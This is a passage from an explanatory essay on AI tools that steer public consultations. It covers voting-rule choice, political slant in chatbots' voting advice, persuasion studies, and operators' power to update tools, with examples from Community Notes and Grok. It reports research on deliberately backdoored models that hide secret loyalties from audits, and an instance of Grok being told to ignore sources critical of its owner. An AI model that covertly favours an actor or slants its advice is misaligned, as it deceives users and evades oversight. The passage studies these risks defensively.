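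Two people's numerical ratings are very different from a thousand residents' written opinions. Du cites research by Waterschoot and colleagues in which models applied voting rules less reliably as groups became more complex. For a real consultation, it would be safer to have ordinary software do the counting, as the Habermas Machine does, and use the model only for reading and writing.

### Choosing a rule by its properties

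A designer can justify a rule by the properties, or axioms, that it satisfies. Suppose the residents with the empty building insist that the rule never pick a plan that would lose to every other plan head to head. That requirement excludes plurality, which chose A. If they also insist that the rule always pick a plan that beats every other plan head to head, only pairwise rules remain.

Supporters of instant runoff point out that ranking a second choice can never hurt your first choice under their rule, an axiom that pairwise rules violate. Pairwise rules may also give inconsistent results when a process splits people up. If majorities within a group form a cycle, the same option can win in both halves of the group and lose in the group as a whole. That might matter for the idea of seating 1,000 people at tables of ten and combining the tables' results in stages.

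Axioms therefore narrow the choice of rule without settling it, and a designer who can guess the likely winner can choose axioms that lead to the result they want. Axioms are still useful because people can discuss them before knowing who will benefit, and anyone can prove whether a rule satisfies them. They are most convincing when they are justified by a known feature of the tool. The Habermas Machine's designers can defend the Schulze method this way, since the method's resistance to vote-splitting does not depend on anyone's opinion of the voting age.

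### Guaranteeing a share of the result

Some rules are designed to represent a range of views instead of picking a single winner. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues combine voting theory with language models that can write new statements. According to Low and colleagues, this approach guarantees that a list of statements will proportionally represent people's free-form opinions. Roughly, if 100 people are to get a list of five statements, no 20 of them who share a view should all end up with statements they like less than one they could have agreed on. A faction of 60 can expect about three of the five statements but can't take all of them.

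This limits the designer, who cannot leave out a large enough minority without breaking a promise that others can test. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the model can write the best statement for any set of people and correctly predict how much each person would like it. If the model is worse at expressing one side's views, the guarantee is weaker for that side.

Proportional lists also suit some purposes better than others. In Collective Constitutional AI, such a list might have included both the statement about the common good and the one about individual liberty. A minister who wants to know what people think would learn more from that list than from one that omits both. But a model that has to follow every principle on the list would have to follow two that contradict each other, and a town with one empty building can carry out only one plan for it.

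### Fixing the rule in advance and reporting several

The designer had so much power because they saw the 55 ballots before choosing a rule. If a designer has to announce the rule before anyone votes, they can only pick a winner by predicting how people will vote. D and E were two points apart under Borda, so even a good forecast could easily have been wrong.

To work, the announcement has to cover more than the name of the rule. For a process like Anthropic's, it would include the number of groups or how the software chooses it, the cut-off, the treatment of passes, and how staff merge similar statements. It should also state how many times the designer will run the process. Early commitment protects least against designers who use a model to predict people's reactions or who have a recent opinion poll, because they may already know enough to choose a rule for its likely result.

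Designers who commit to a rule in advance may discover halfway through that it works badly, for example because the software has split a united group in two or a cut-off excludes almost everything. They should be able to correct the problem, as long as they publish the result under the original rule next to the corrected one.

Publishing results under several rules would also show participants which results depend on the choice of rule. If plurality, Borda and pairwise majority all favour the same plan, participants don't need to worry about which rule the designer preferred. For the public constitution, listing each statement's overall support next to its group-aware score would have revealed any statement that was popular but divisive. Du's results suggest that language models can already lay out such alternatives for small groups when a user asks.

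A sponsor who receives a list of five winners still has to choose one, though, and can choose the most convenient. The designer also decides which rules to include. Du mentions work on formal methods for choosing one rule from several, but somebody would have to choose the method. It is simpler to announce one binding rule beforehand and publish the results under the others for comparison, which combines the two safeguards. If the residents' council had announced Borda, it would have to carry out plan D, and the residents could see in the same report that E came within two points and would have won a direct vote by 28 to 27.

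## How training data and source material tilt the model

Two designers can ask the same question and use the same voting rule, yet get different results because they built on different models. In Du's experiment, for example, GPT and Claude often recommended different options from identical ratings. A model that drafts statements or summarises comments has tendencies from its training, and its output also depends on the source material it uses while answering. Some of these tendencies are political, and the designer of a steering tool may not know about them.

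### Five places where a slant can enter

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If most of the writing on a dispute comes from one side, the model will probably express that side's arguments more fluently. The company developing the model then has people compare answers and trains it to produce the kind they prefer. If these raters dislike blunt language, the model may learn to avoid blunt opinions too. Some companies also train their models on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution.

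The remaining two sources come in after training. A tool's operator adds instructions that the model receives with each user message. Many tools also search the web or a set of documents and pass the results to the model.

| Source of slant | Who controls it | Could a user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| General training text | The model's maker selects it, but writers and website owners decide what is available | Only by testing the answers |
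| Human ratings | The model's maker, which picks the raters and writes their guidelines | Only by testing the answers |
| Written principles | The model's maker | Partly, if the company publishes them |
| Instructions at deployment | The operator | Only if the operator publishes them |
| Retrieved sources | The operator, the search provider and website owners | Partly, if the tool shows its links |

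*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found bias in training data and showed that the phrasing of instructions can easily introduce more. The Collective Constitutional AI project showed that written principles can also matter, and in its Model Spec consultation, OpenAI suspected that human ratings had an effect.

Instructions are the easiest way to slant a model. Fisher and colleagues made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 by only adding text before each message. They then gave these and a neutral version the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

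### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

Before Japan's lower house election in February 2026, some voters asked chatbots for advice. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a 42-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about the candidates in his home constituency. He sometimes suspected it was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he instructed it to answer as a neutral third party.

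In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested AI voting advice using invented voters. They sent 36,300 requests to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the campaign. Each request gave the voter's gender and region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also gave the voter's top policy priority and their opinion on it. The model had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties.

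The table shows how often each model recommended the Japanese Communist Party when the voter gave no opinion, and how many percentage points three left-leaning opinions added or subtracted.

| Model | No opinion given | Keep the constitution as it is | Move away from nuclear power | End the consumption tax on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.5% | +54.4 | +74.6 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.3% | +65.8 | +27.5 | −7.3 |
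| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | +37.3 | +32.1 | +5.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web search | 1.6% | +97.4 | +90.5 | 1.6 lower |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X search | 0.0% | +98.4 | +66.9 | 0.0 |

Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, were as left-leaning as the Communists on the constitution and nuclear power. An even split would have given each of the three about a third of the recommendations. Gemini was fairly close to that on the constitution, but both versions of Grok recommended the Communists almost every time. The tilt also depended on the issue. The models recommended the Communists to hardly any voters who wanted to end the tax on food, although the party wanted to cut or abolish the whole tax.

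Refusals also varied with the voter's opinions. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party in about 20% of its answers overall, but in over 37% when the voter wanted fewer foreign workers or stricter rules for permanent residents.

### Why the models favoured one party

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which Japanese websites AI systems can read. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are completely open, while many major news sites do not permit AI companies' crawlers to collect their pages. Party sites, mainly the Communist Party's, were the largest group of sources in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers.

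Miyazaki and Hall also asked four of the models to label 30 web pages as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models nearly always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, but they sometimes labelled party pages as news. *Akahata* is hard to classify because it prints news reports and signed editorials and looks like any other newspaper.

However, open web pages can explain only part of the tilt. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet they had the strongest tilt on the constitution. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test in March with web search turned off. Left-leaning opinions still pushed all four models they tried towards the Communists, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the larger Claude Opus 4.6, such opinions added 43 points to the party's share with search and 42 without.

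Open party pages may also have been overrepresented in the models' training text. That would be a similar cause acting earlier, but the study did not separate the effect of training text from other influences on the models.

Nobody seems to have designed this tilt. OpenAI, Google and xAI compete with each other, so it would be strange if all three had decided to help Japan's Communists. The newspapers were protecting their work, while the Communist Party had put its newspaper online for anyone to read. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post about the findings, reports that Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each.

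An accident like this becomes capture only if a company learns about the tilt and keeps it because it likes the effect. But outsiders could exploit the weakness on purpose. Suppose a town's consultation assistant searches the web for background on a proposed bypass. If the local newspaper blocks crawlers and a campaign group's site is open, residents may get the campaign's account of the traffic figures. The road builders might then publish their own open news site so that the assistant uses their account next time.

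Asking a model to be neutral, as the man in Asia News Network's report did, would not give it access to a blocked newspaper. Links would at least let users see where the information came from, but Gemini 2.5 Flash included them in only 0.1% of its answers.

Some changes of sources have little effect. The two versions of Grok used the same model, but only one could search posts on X as well as the web. No party's share of recommendations differed by more than two percentage points between them.

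### Can a slanted model change people's minds?

The Japanese study measured what models recommended to invented voters, not whether real voters would have followed the advice. Fisher and colleagues tested the effect on people by having 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, talk to the liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants did not know the model might be biased.

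In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services, and could change the division after discussing it with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, mostly to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved 6.6% of the budget out of public safety and added 5.0% to education.

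The neutral version also affected opinions, so a model that doesn't take sides can still change what people think. On the two policies that liberals usually support, it moved both Republicans and Democrats in a liberal direction, and the liberal version had no significant further effect. Perhaps these policies sound appealing when explained plainly.

About 54% of the people who talked to a biased version noticed the bias, but it seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

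A slanted model can also influence people by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text for one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were about twice as likely to write a post that agreed with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side.

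*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found a similar effect on more divisive subjects. Its two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, covered subjects including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

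People's opinions shifted less when they saw the same arguments as a list than when they got them as suggestions while writing. *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026), a summary of the research, points to the familiar psychological finding that people come to believe what they write. It also notes that the researchers built the biased assistant for the experiment and measured opinions straight afterwards, so ordinary commercial tools might have a smaller effect, and it might fade.

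Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), an independent team, later studied a different kind of AI-assisted writing. In *The As-If Machine*, people wrote stories about how a policy problem might affect their own lives, with an AI that supplied a scenario and suggested text. A comparison group used the same system to write about something unrelated. In the experiment on attacks on satellites, with 894 people, writing the stories raised support for protective policies by 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the top quarter. In the experiment on science funding, with 1,007 people, the difference was only 0.10 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. People who already knew about science funding hardly changed their attitudes.

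The AI supplied a scenario rather than arguing for a position, so this was not a replication. But it suggests that a steering tool would have more influence over an unfamiliar technical question than over a road residents drive every day.

### Do warnings protect people?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people talked with a model instructed to change their minds. Across two studies with about 3,200 people, a warning beforehand reduced the model's persuasive effect by roughly 46%. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than a suggestion they have already worked into their own text. Designers of a consultation that offers both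 a chatbot and a writing assistant therefore should not assume that the same warning will work for both.

People's beliefs about a model may also affect how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's arguments against economic misconceptions and found that people were harder to persuade if they saw the model as politically biased. An operator who hides a known slant would therefore probably have more influence than one who admits it. However, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that the country a model supposedly came from made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness.

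*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about AI persuasion are exaggerated, partly because lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce at scale. That may be right about elections, where months can pass between a conversation and a vote. But a steering tool often records people's answers within minutes, so if a resident returns to their original view the following week, the council may already have its result.

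### When a civic group builds on a company's model

Few civic groups can train their own model, so most build on a company's model and inherit its limits. The company decides how the model behaves in general, and the group adds instructions and documents within those bounds.

Team Mirai's chatbot, which ran on Claude, had restrictions in both layers. Wichers points out that this makes it hard to say who decides which conflicts such a tool will discuss. Wahl.Chat, a site for Germany's 2025 federal election, had a further layer. It promised neutral answers based on the parties' programmes, but *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) reports that it also used Perplexity to add context and current information. Its neutrality therefore depended partly on Perplexity and on which websites Perplexity could read.

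Suppose residents complain that a housing association's AI assistant avoids questions about evictions. The association can look for the cause by sending the same questions to the model without the instructions it added. If the answers improve, it can rewrite those instructions; if not, it may have to change models or handle the subject without the assistant. The association may sincerely call the tool neutral, since it never asked for the restriction and may not have known about it.

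Layering can also protect participants, because a company's limits may stop an operator from using the tool to manipulate people, for example by writing a different persuasive message for each resident. The same limits would stop a group with good reasons to tailor its messages, and the group has little say over them.

### Hidden loyalties

A company might also slant a model deliberately and hide it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation intentionally given to a model to advance a specific actor's interests. A steering tool built on such a model could favour that actor on the few questions that mattered to them and look fair on the rest, because the loyalty would be designed to escape participants' notice.

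Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, treat this mainly as a future danger, once governments and armies use much more capable systems. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent model, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover. They expected it to become easier as AI systems took over developing new models and fewer people watched. Their estimate may already be out of date.

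The evidence so far comes mostly from models that researchers altered on purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours, so an operator cannot rule out a hidden loyalty by questioning a model about it. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that researchers can already build simple examples of secretly loyal models that pass tests based only on a model's answers.

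Kwon and colleagues also mention a released model that looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can favour an individual, but it doesn't prove a secret loyalty, which would require someone to have intended the behaviour and concealed it. None of this evidence confirms a secret loyalty in a steering tool.

Finding a tilt also requires someone with a motive to look for it. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* argues that US government agencies have good reason to look for models that favour their developers, but not for models that favour the government. It says no independent body currently tests for this. A parish council choosing a summariser can probably ignore the risk. A government using an AI company's model to consult the public on AI regulation has more reason for concern, although an ordinary slant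 from training is the more likely problem.

### Can designers correct the slant?

A designer can often reduce a measured slant by changing the instructions, the sources or the model, but first has to decide what a fair result would be. For a voter who wants to keep Japan's constitution as it is, a chatbot could recommend the three parties that share that view equally often, or favour whichever has the most seats. Listing all three and explaining how they differ would be simpler, because the model would not have to choose one.

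Designers can also influence the results of older voting advice websites, which use a fixed formula to compare the user's answers with every party's. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote that found small choices about questions, weights and formulas can change the recommendations substantially.

Suppose a voter answers 4 to each of three questions on a scale from 0 to 4. Party A's answers are 3, 3 and 2, and party B's are 4, 4 and 1. If the site adds up the differences, A differs from the voter by 4 and B by 3, so B is closer. If it squares the differences first, which penalises large disagreements more, the totals are 6 for A and 9 for B, so A is closer. The formula decides the recommendation, but anyone who knows it can repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with a chatbot's training.

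Comparing several models can also reveal a slant. For example, it would have shown that GPT-5 Mini refused far more often than Grok. But models can share errors, so a user who asked all five about the constitution might have wrongly taken their shared preference for the Communists as confirmation.

Nobody can list everything that shaped a human mediator's opinions, but people can ask where a mediator comes from and what they have worked on, and parties to a private dispute can often reject one they distrust. The nearest equivalent for a steering tool would be to publish the model it uses, its instructions and the sources it can search.

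Software is much easier to test in advance than a human adviser. Miyazaki and Hall ran tens of thousands of invented voters through five models in a week, and no one could test an adviser that way. Before its consultation opens, a council could write a few hundred invented comments for and against its bypass, run them through the summariser, and check whether it treats equally strong arguments on each side the same.

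## Who can change the tool after people rely on it

Update power is the ability to change a tool's model, prompts or rules after people have come to rely on it. A council might test its summariser before a consultation opens, but if the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the later comments go through a version the council hasn't tested.

A designer may publish the tool's instructions, announce a fair voting rule and test the model for slant, but whoever can update the tool later can undo these or any other guarantees. An operator who changes a rule after a year of use also knows more than one who picks it at the start, because the operator can see from the results whom each rule would favour. Participants who have built their routines around the tool may also accept a change that they would have rejected on the first day.

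Community Notes, the crowd-rated notes on X, is probably the best-documented case. X publishes the code, the ratings and a log of rule changes, and it has changed the rules many times.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then finds the numbers that best fit millions of ratings in this formula:

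predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how positive raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this particular rater is. The software infers the viewpoints, which run from negative to positive, from who tends to agree with whom. Nobody tells it what the two sides are, but Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice they closely match left and right. The note term is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain.

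Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, the rater term 0.1, the note term 0.3 and the note's viewpoint 0.4. For a rater whose viewpoint is 0.8, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.92. For a rater with the same rater term but a viewpoint of −0.8, it predicts 0.28. Raters on one side would strongly favour this note, but only the note term of 0.3 counts towards showing it.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that a note has to reach a note term of 0.40 to appear. Its viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass some further checks. The software pulls note terms towards zero, so that a few enthusiastic ratings are not enough:

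note term = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and unexplained approval is the gap between a rating and what the rest of the formula predicts. In effect, every note starts with about nine extra ratings of zero.

A note with an average of 0.45 and 80 ratings scores 0.405 and narrowly passes. If X raised the threshold to 0.42, the same note would need 126 ratings to pass.

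| Average unexplained approval | Ratings needed at 0.40 | Ratings needed at 0.42 | Ratings needed at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 48 | 81 |
| 0.45 | 72 | 126 | Never appears |

Notes that need more ratings often don't get them. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that passed the other main checks and had high enough average approval, but had too few ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day. A small rise in the threshold would therefore hide many notes permanently.

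X could also hide the note while truthfully telling everyone that the threshold was still 0.40. The figure of 8.97 comes from a penalty that X sets. If X made the penalty a fifth larger, the figure would be about 10.76, and the note with 80 ratings would score 0.397.

### How X has changed the rules

Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, at first used a majority rule under which a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with the bridging formula above.

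*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. It maps who rated whose notes well or badly, and scores how neatly the contributors split into two opposing camps. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. So contributors disagreed with each other more, but their disagreements followed the divide between the two camps less closely. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods. Ten outside evaluators also rated the later notes higher on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference could be due to chance.

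Other things changed on the platform in those months, so the study can't prove that the new rule caused the shift. If the rule did cause it, an update can change how people rate notes as well as which notes appear, so old ratings can't fully predict what a new rule will do.

The company told raters about the 2022 change in a banner on the rating page. It has recorded many later changes in a technical guide that few users would think to read. X's *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) describes one of them, a second test for notes on certain topics. X chose the topics and identified them by words such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo". At launch the test could only stop notes from appearing, so notes on the topics X chose had to meet a stricter standard.

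The share of notes that appeared on X fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Laprevotte says X tightened its thresholds, which may explain part of the fall. A shortage of raters would also lower the share, since notes with few ratings rarely appear.

X later made it easier for some notes to appear. Since late 2025 it has run a second scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. In a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, researchers attributed a November 2025 scoring pilot to complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

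### Musk's promise to "fix" the system

In February 2025 Donald Trump claimed, without evidence, that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of their president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Contributors to X's Community Notes attached notes to posts that repeated the claim. On 20 February X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a post attacking a note that put Zelensky's approval at 57%. Musk complained that the system "is increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and said he was working to fix it (Washington Examiner, *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes*, 2025).

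Musk had a personal stake. CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) reports that at least five of his own posts received notes that week, and only two of those notes were still visible a few days later. When Musk called one note false, contributors added another pointing out that X was not supposed to choose which notes appear. CJR also found that Musk had not said what the fix would be.

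The last change that X's log of rule changes lists before Musk's promise is dated 12 December 2024. The log then lists changes on 28 February, 3 March, 17 March and 18 March (X, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | What X changed |
|---|---|
| 28 February | A note counts as "not helpful" if raters on both sides give it low marks. More notes containing a topic's keywords go through the topic test. |
| 3 March | Every note waits at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, and doubtful ones wait up to 180. Before, only doubtful notes waited, for 30 minutes. |
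| 17 March | A note on a listed topic waits longer if the topic test does not yet have enough ratings. |
| 18 March | Sudden bursts of ratings, and the ratings of other notes on the same post, help determine which notes wait. |

X said the waiting periods were meant to reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish. But posts keep spreading during the wait. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. If reposting fades at a steady rate, about 6% of the remaining reposts happen during a 30-minute wait, and about 29% during a three-hour wait.

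Nothing in the log connects these changes to Musk, and none of them applies only to notes on his posts. The first came eight days after his promise, which is little time to design, test and release a new scoring rule, so the engineers may well have started earlier. But four changes in 18 days, after 11 weeks without any, looks like more than routine maintenance. The change to the topic test deserves the closest look, because if X's list of topics included the war in Ukraine, notes about Zelensky became more likely to face the higher bar.

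Under the swap test, an owner who admired Zelensky might have made the same changes, since notes that repeatedly appear and disappear annoy everybody. But longer waits benefit people whose posts attract notes, including Musk. The evidence shows that one man could promise to change the system because he disliked its results, but not that he got the results he wanted.

### Why the rules sometimes have to change

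Musk was right that people can game Community Notes, although he gave no evidence that governments had done so. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were hostile and marked down notes they recognised as helpful. A coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the notes it targeted.

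Hostile raters who marked down helpful notes of every kind could break the system, even without coordinating. The software ignores raters whose ratings usually differ from the eventual outcome, which works well while hostile raters are few. Once they make up around 12% of raters, they begin to shift the outcome itself, so the software no longer filters them out. In the simulation, only unhelpful notes then appeared.

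Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, count about 605,000 people who write or rate notes in a month. A campaign equal to 12% of them would need more than 70,000 accounts on the real platform. Simulation results also depend on their assumptions. Truong and colleagues found that the software hid over 40% of helpful notes in large simulations even when every rater was honest.

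Hiding a few chosen notes takes far less effort. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked to remove notes from posts by the UK's Conservative Party and its candidates during the 2024 election. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected. Notes on 84 posts disappeared more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

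If X could never change its rules, attackers could study the published code, practise on their own computers and keep using whatever worked. In May 2025 X extended its software's ability to detect coordination between contributors. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes X as saying that suspiciously similar ratings no longer help a note to appear. According to Social Media Today, the software in effect treats the coordinated ratings as if they came from a single user.

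This change came closest to what Musk had promised of any made in those months, and there is a good case for it whatever his motives were. But people who honestly share an opinion also tend to give similar ratings, and X decides how much similarity is suspicious. If it set the limit too low, it could discount a real community in the name of stopping manipulation. The tool needs updates, so it is reasonable to give somebody the power to make them, but others should be able to see what that person changes.

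### The growing share of AI-written notes

X's biggest recent change to Community Notes came in September 2025, when it let in the first AI writers, which are programs that propose notes automatically but cannot rate them. The *Introduction* to Community Notes once told users that X "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes", except when notes break its rules.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI accounts wrote 0.2% of all notes that month and 12.7% in March 2026. Their share of the notes that appear on X grew faster. It averaged 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

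Outsiders had trouble finding out who ran these accounts. R Street noted that X had not published the operators' identities, and Indicator described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But in September, X's own team reported that a single system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of visible notes between 2 and 29 June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). X's team built the system, which operates through several accounts.

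The change may have made the notes better. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all scored the AI's notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. Among notes that received a final verdict, R Street found that 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

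X also put limits on its own system. Miller and colleagues explain that the Community Writer has to use the same public interface and quotas as outside AI writers, and that X has published its code. Human raters still decide whether a note appears.

However, raters can only approve notes that have been written. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts are likely to earn a visible note, and prioritizes those posts. If an update lowered the predictions for posts on one subject, fewer notes on that subject would reach raters, even if the scoring rules stayed the same. Human writers could write the missing notes, but they might not. Of the posts with a visible note in June, 42% had successful notes only from AI systems.

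X also sets the quotas for everyone. An AI writer with a success rate of 10% (notes rated unhelpful count against it) may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. By changing these figures, X could shift work towards its own writer or away from it.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

The Community Writer drafts notes with two versions of Grok, the model from X's sister company xAI. Grok's history as a public chatbot shows how quickly an operator can change a model's answers.

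In February 2025, days after Musk's promise, users switched on a setting that displays Grok's reasoning and found instructions to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. CJR reports that the chatbot briefly left out unflattering mentions of both men. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had made the change without asking and that the team had reversed it.

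In May of that year, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July, after a further update, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions responsible.

People noticed all three changes because the answers were bizarre or the chatbot displayed its instructions. Someone who told a summariser to give slightly less space to one side would leave no such clue. The February change also clearly failed the swap test, since it favoured the company's owner by name. It lasted only briefly because users could see the reasoning and complain.

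These incidents involved the public chatbot. The Community Writer has its own instructions, so the incidents are not evidence that anyone has slanted a note. But a group that builds a steering tool on a company's model faces the same risk, because the company can replace the model even if the group writes its own instructions.

### How to limit update power

An operator can start to reassure participants by publishing every version of the tool and announcing changes in advance. X publishes every version of its scoring software, but it says on its code page that it develops the software internally and exports the code when it deploys an update. Outsiders therefore cannot learn about a new rule, or object to it, before it takes effect.

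Advance notice would fix this, but announcing a defence against coordinated ratings would also warn attackers, so X has a reasonable excuse for releasing one without notice. That excuse doesn't apply to raising a threshold or adding a topic to the list, which an operator could announce weeks ahead.

Outsiders can also notice small changes from their effects if the data are public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated scores for notes by first-time authors and found that 77.9% of those scoring between 0.39 and 0.40, just below the threshold for being shown, had been visible at some point. The share was far lower among notes that scored slightly less. The difference comes from a tolerance of 0.01, described in X's documentation, which lets a visible note slip to 0.39 before it disappears.

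Another limit is to pin the version, which means fixing the model, instructions and rules for a set period. Miller and colleagues paused all updates to the Community Writer and its feeds for four weeks in June 2026 to measure a stable system. Many consultations last about that long, and a council could require its supplier to do the same from the first comment to the final report.

Pinning a model to one version is harder when a company hosts it. AI companies often let customers choose a dated version, but they retire old versions after a while. A group that needs the same model for years would have to choose one with public weights and run its own copy, which would also keep the model's faults.

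An operator can also protect old decisions from new rules. Community Notes locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created, so X can't hide thousands of old notes by changing the scoring rules later. The lock also preserves mistakes, but it limits the effect of rule changes to recent and future notes.

The most informative safeguard is to rerun old cases under the new version before adopting it. Laprevotte did this for a proposed rule, using 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. The rule shows a note only if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. It also requires that no note X's system has rated unhelpful has evidence at least as strong as the new note's, that the new note's total support reaches a minimum, and that the new note would still qualify after one more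 strongly negative rating.

The proposed rule would have shown 75.4% of the notes that X showed, plus 35,945 others. It would have shown the notes that both systems chose a median of 0.9 hours earlier. To compare quality where the systems disagreed, Laprevotte used ratings already in X's data from a sample of the rater population. These raters had found the added notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's system showed. Before any update, an operator could likewise publish how many results would change, in which direction, and whether people consider the new results better.

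Laprevotte designed the rule to be faster, but tying new decisions to old ones would also make it harder for X to secretly raise the standard a note must meet to be shown. Someone whose note was hidden could point to visible notes with weaker support on every measure and ask for an explanation. X could still replace the rule itself.

Reruns assume that people would have given the same ratings under the new rule, and the 2022 change suggests that they might not have. Computing power can also limit what a rerun covers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could recalculate each note's final score, but reconstructing the scores at every past moment would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power than they had.

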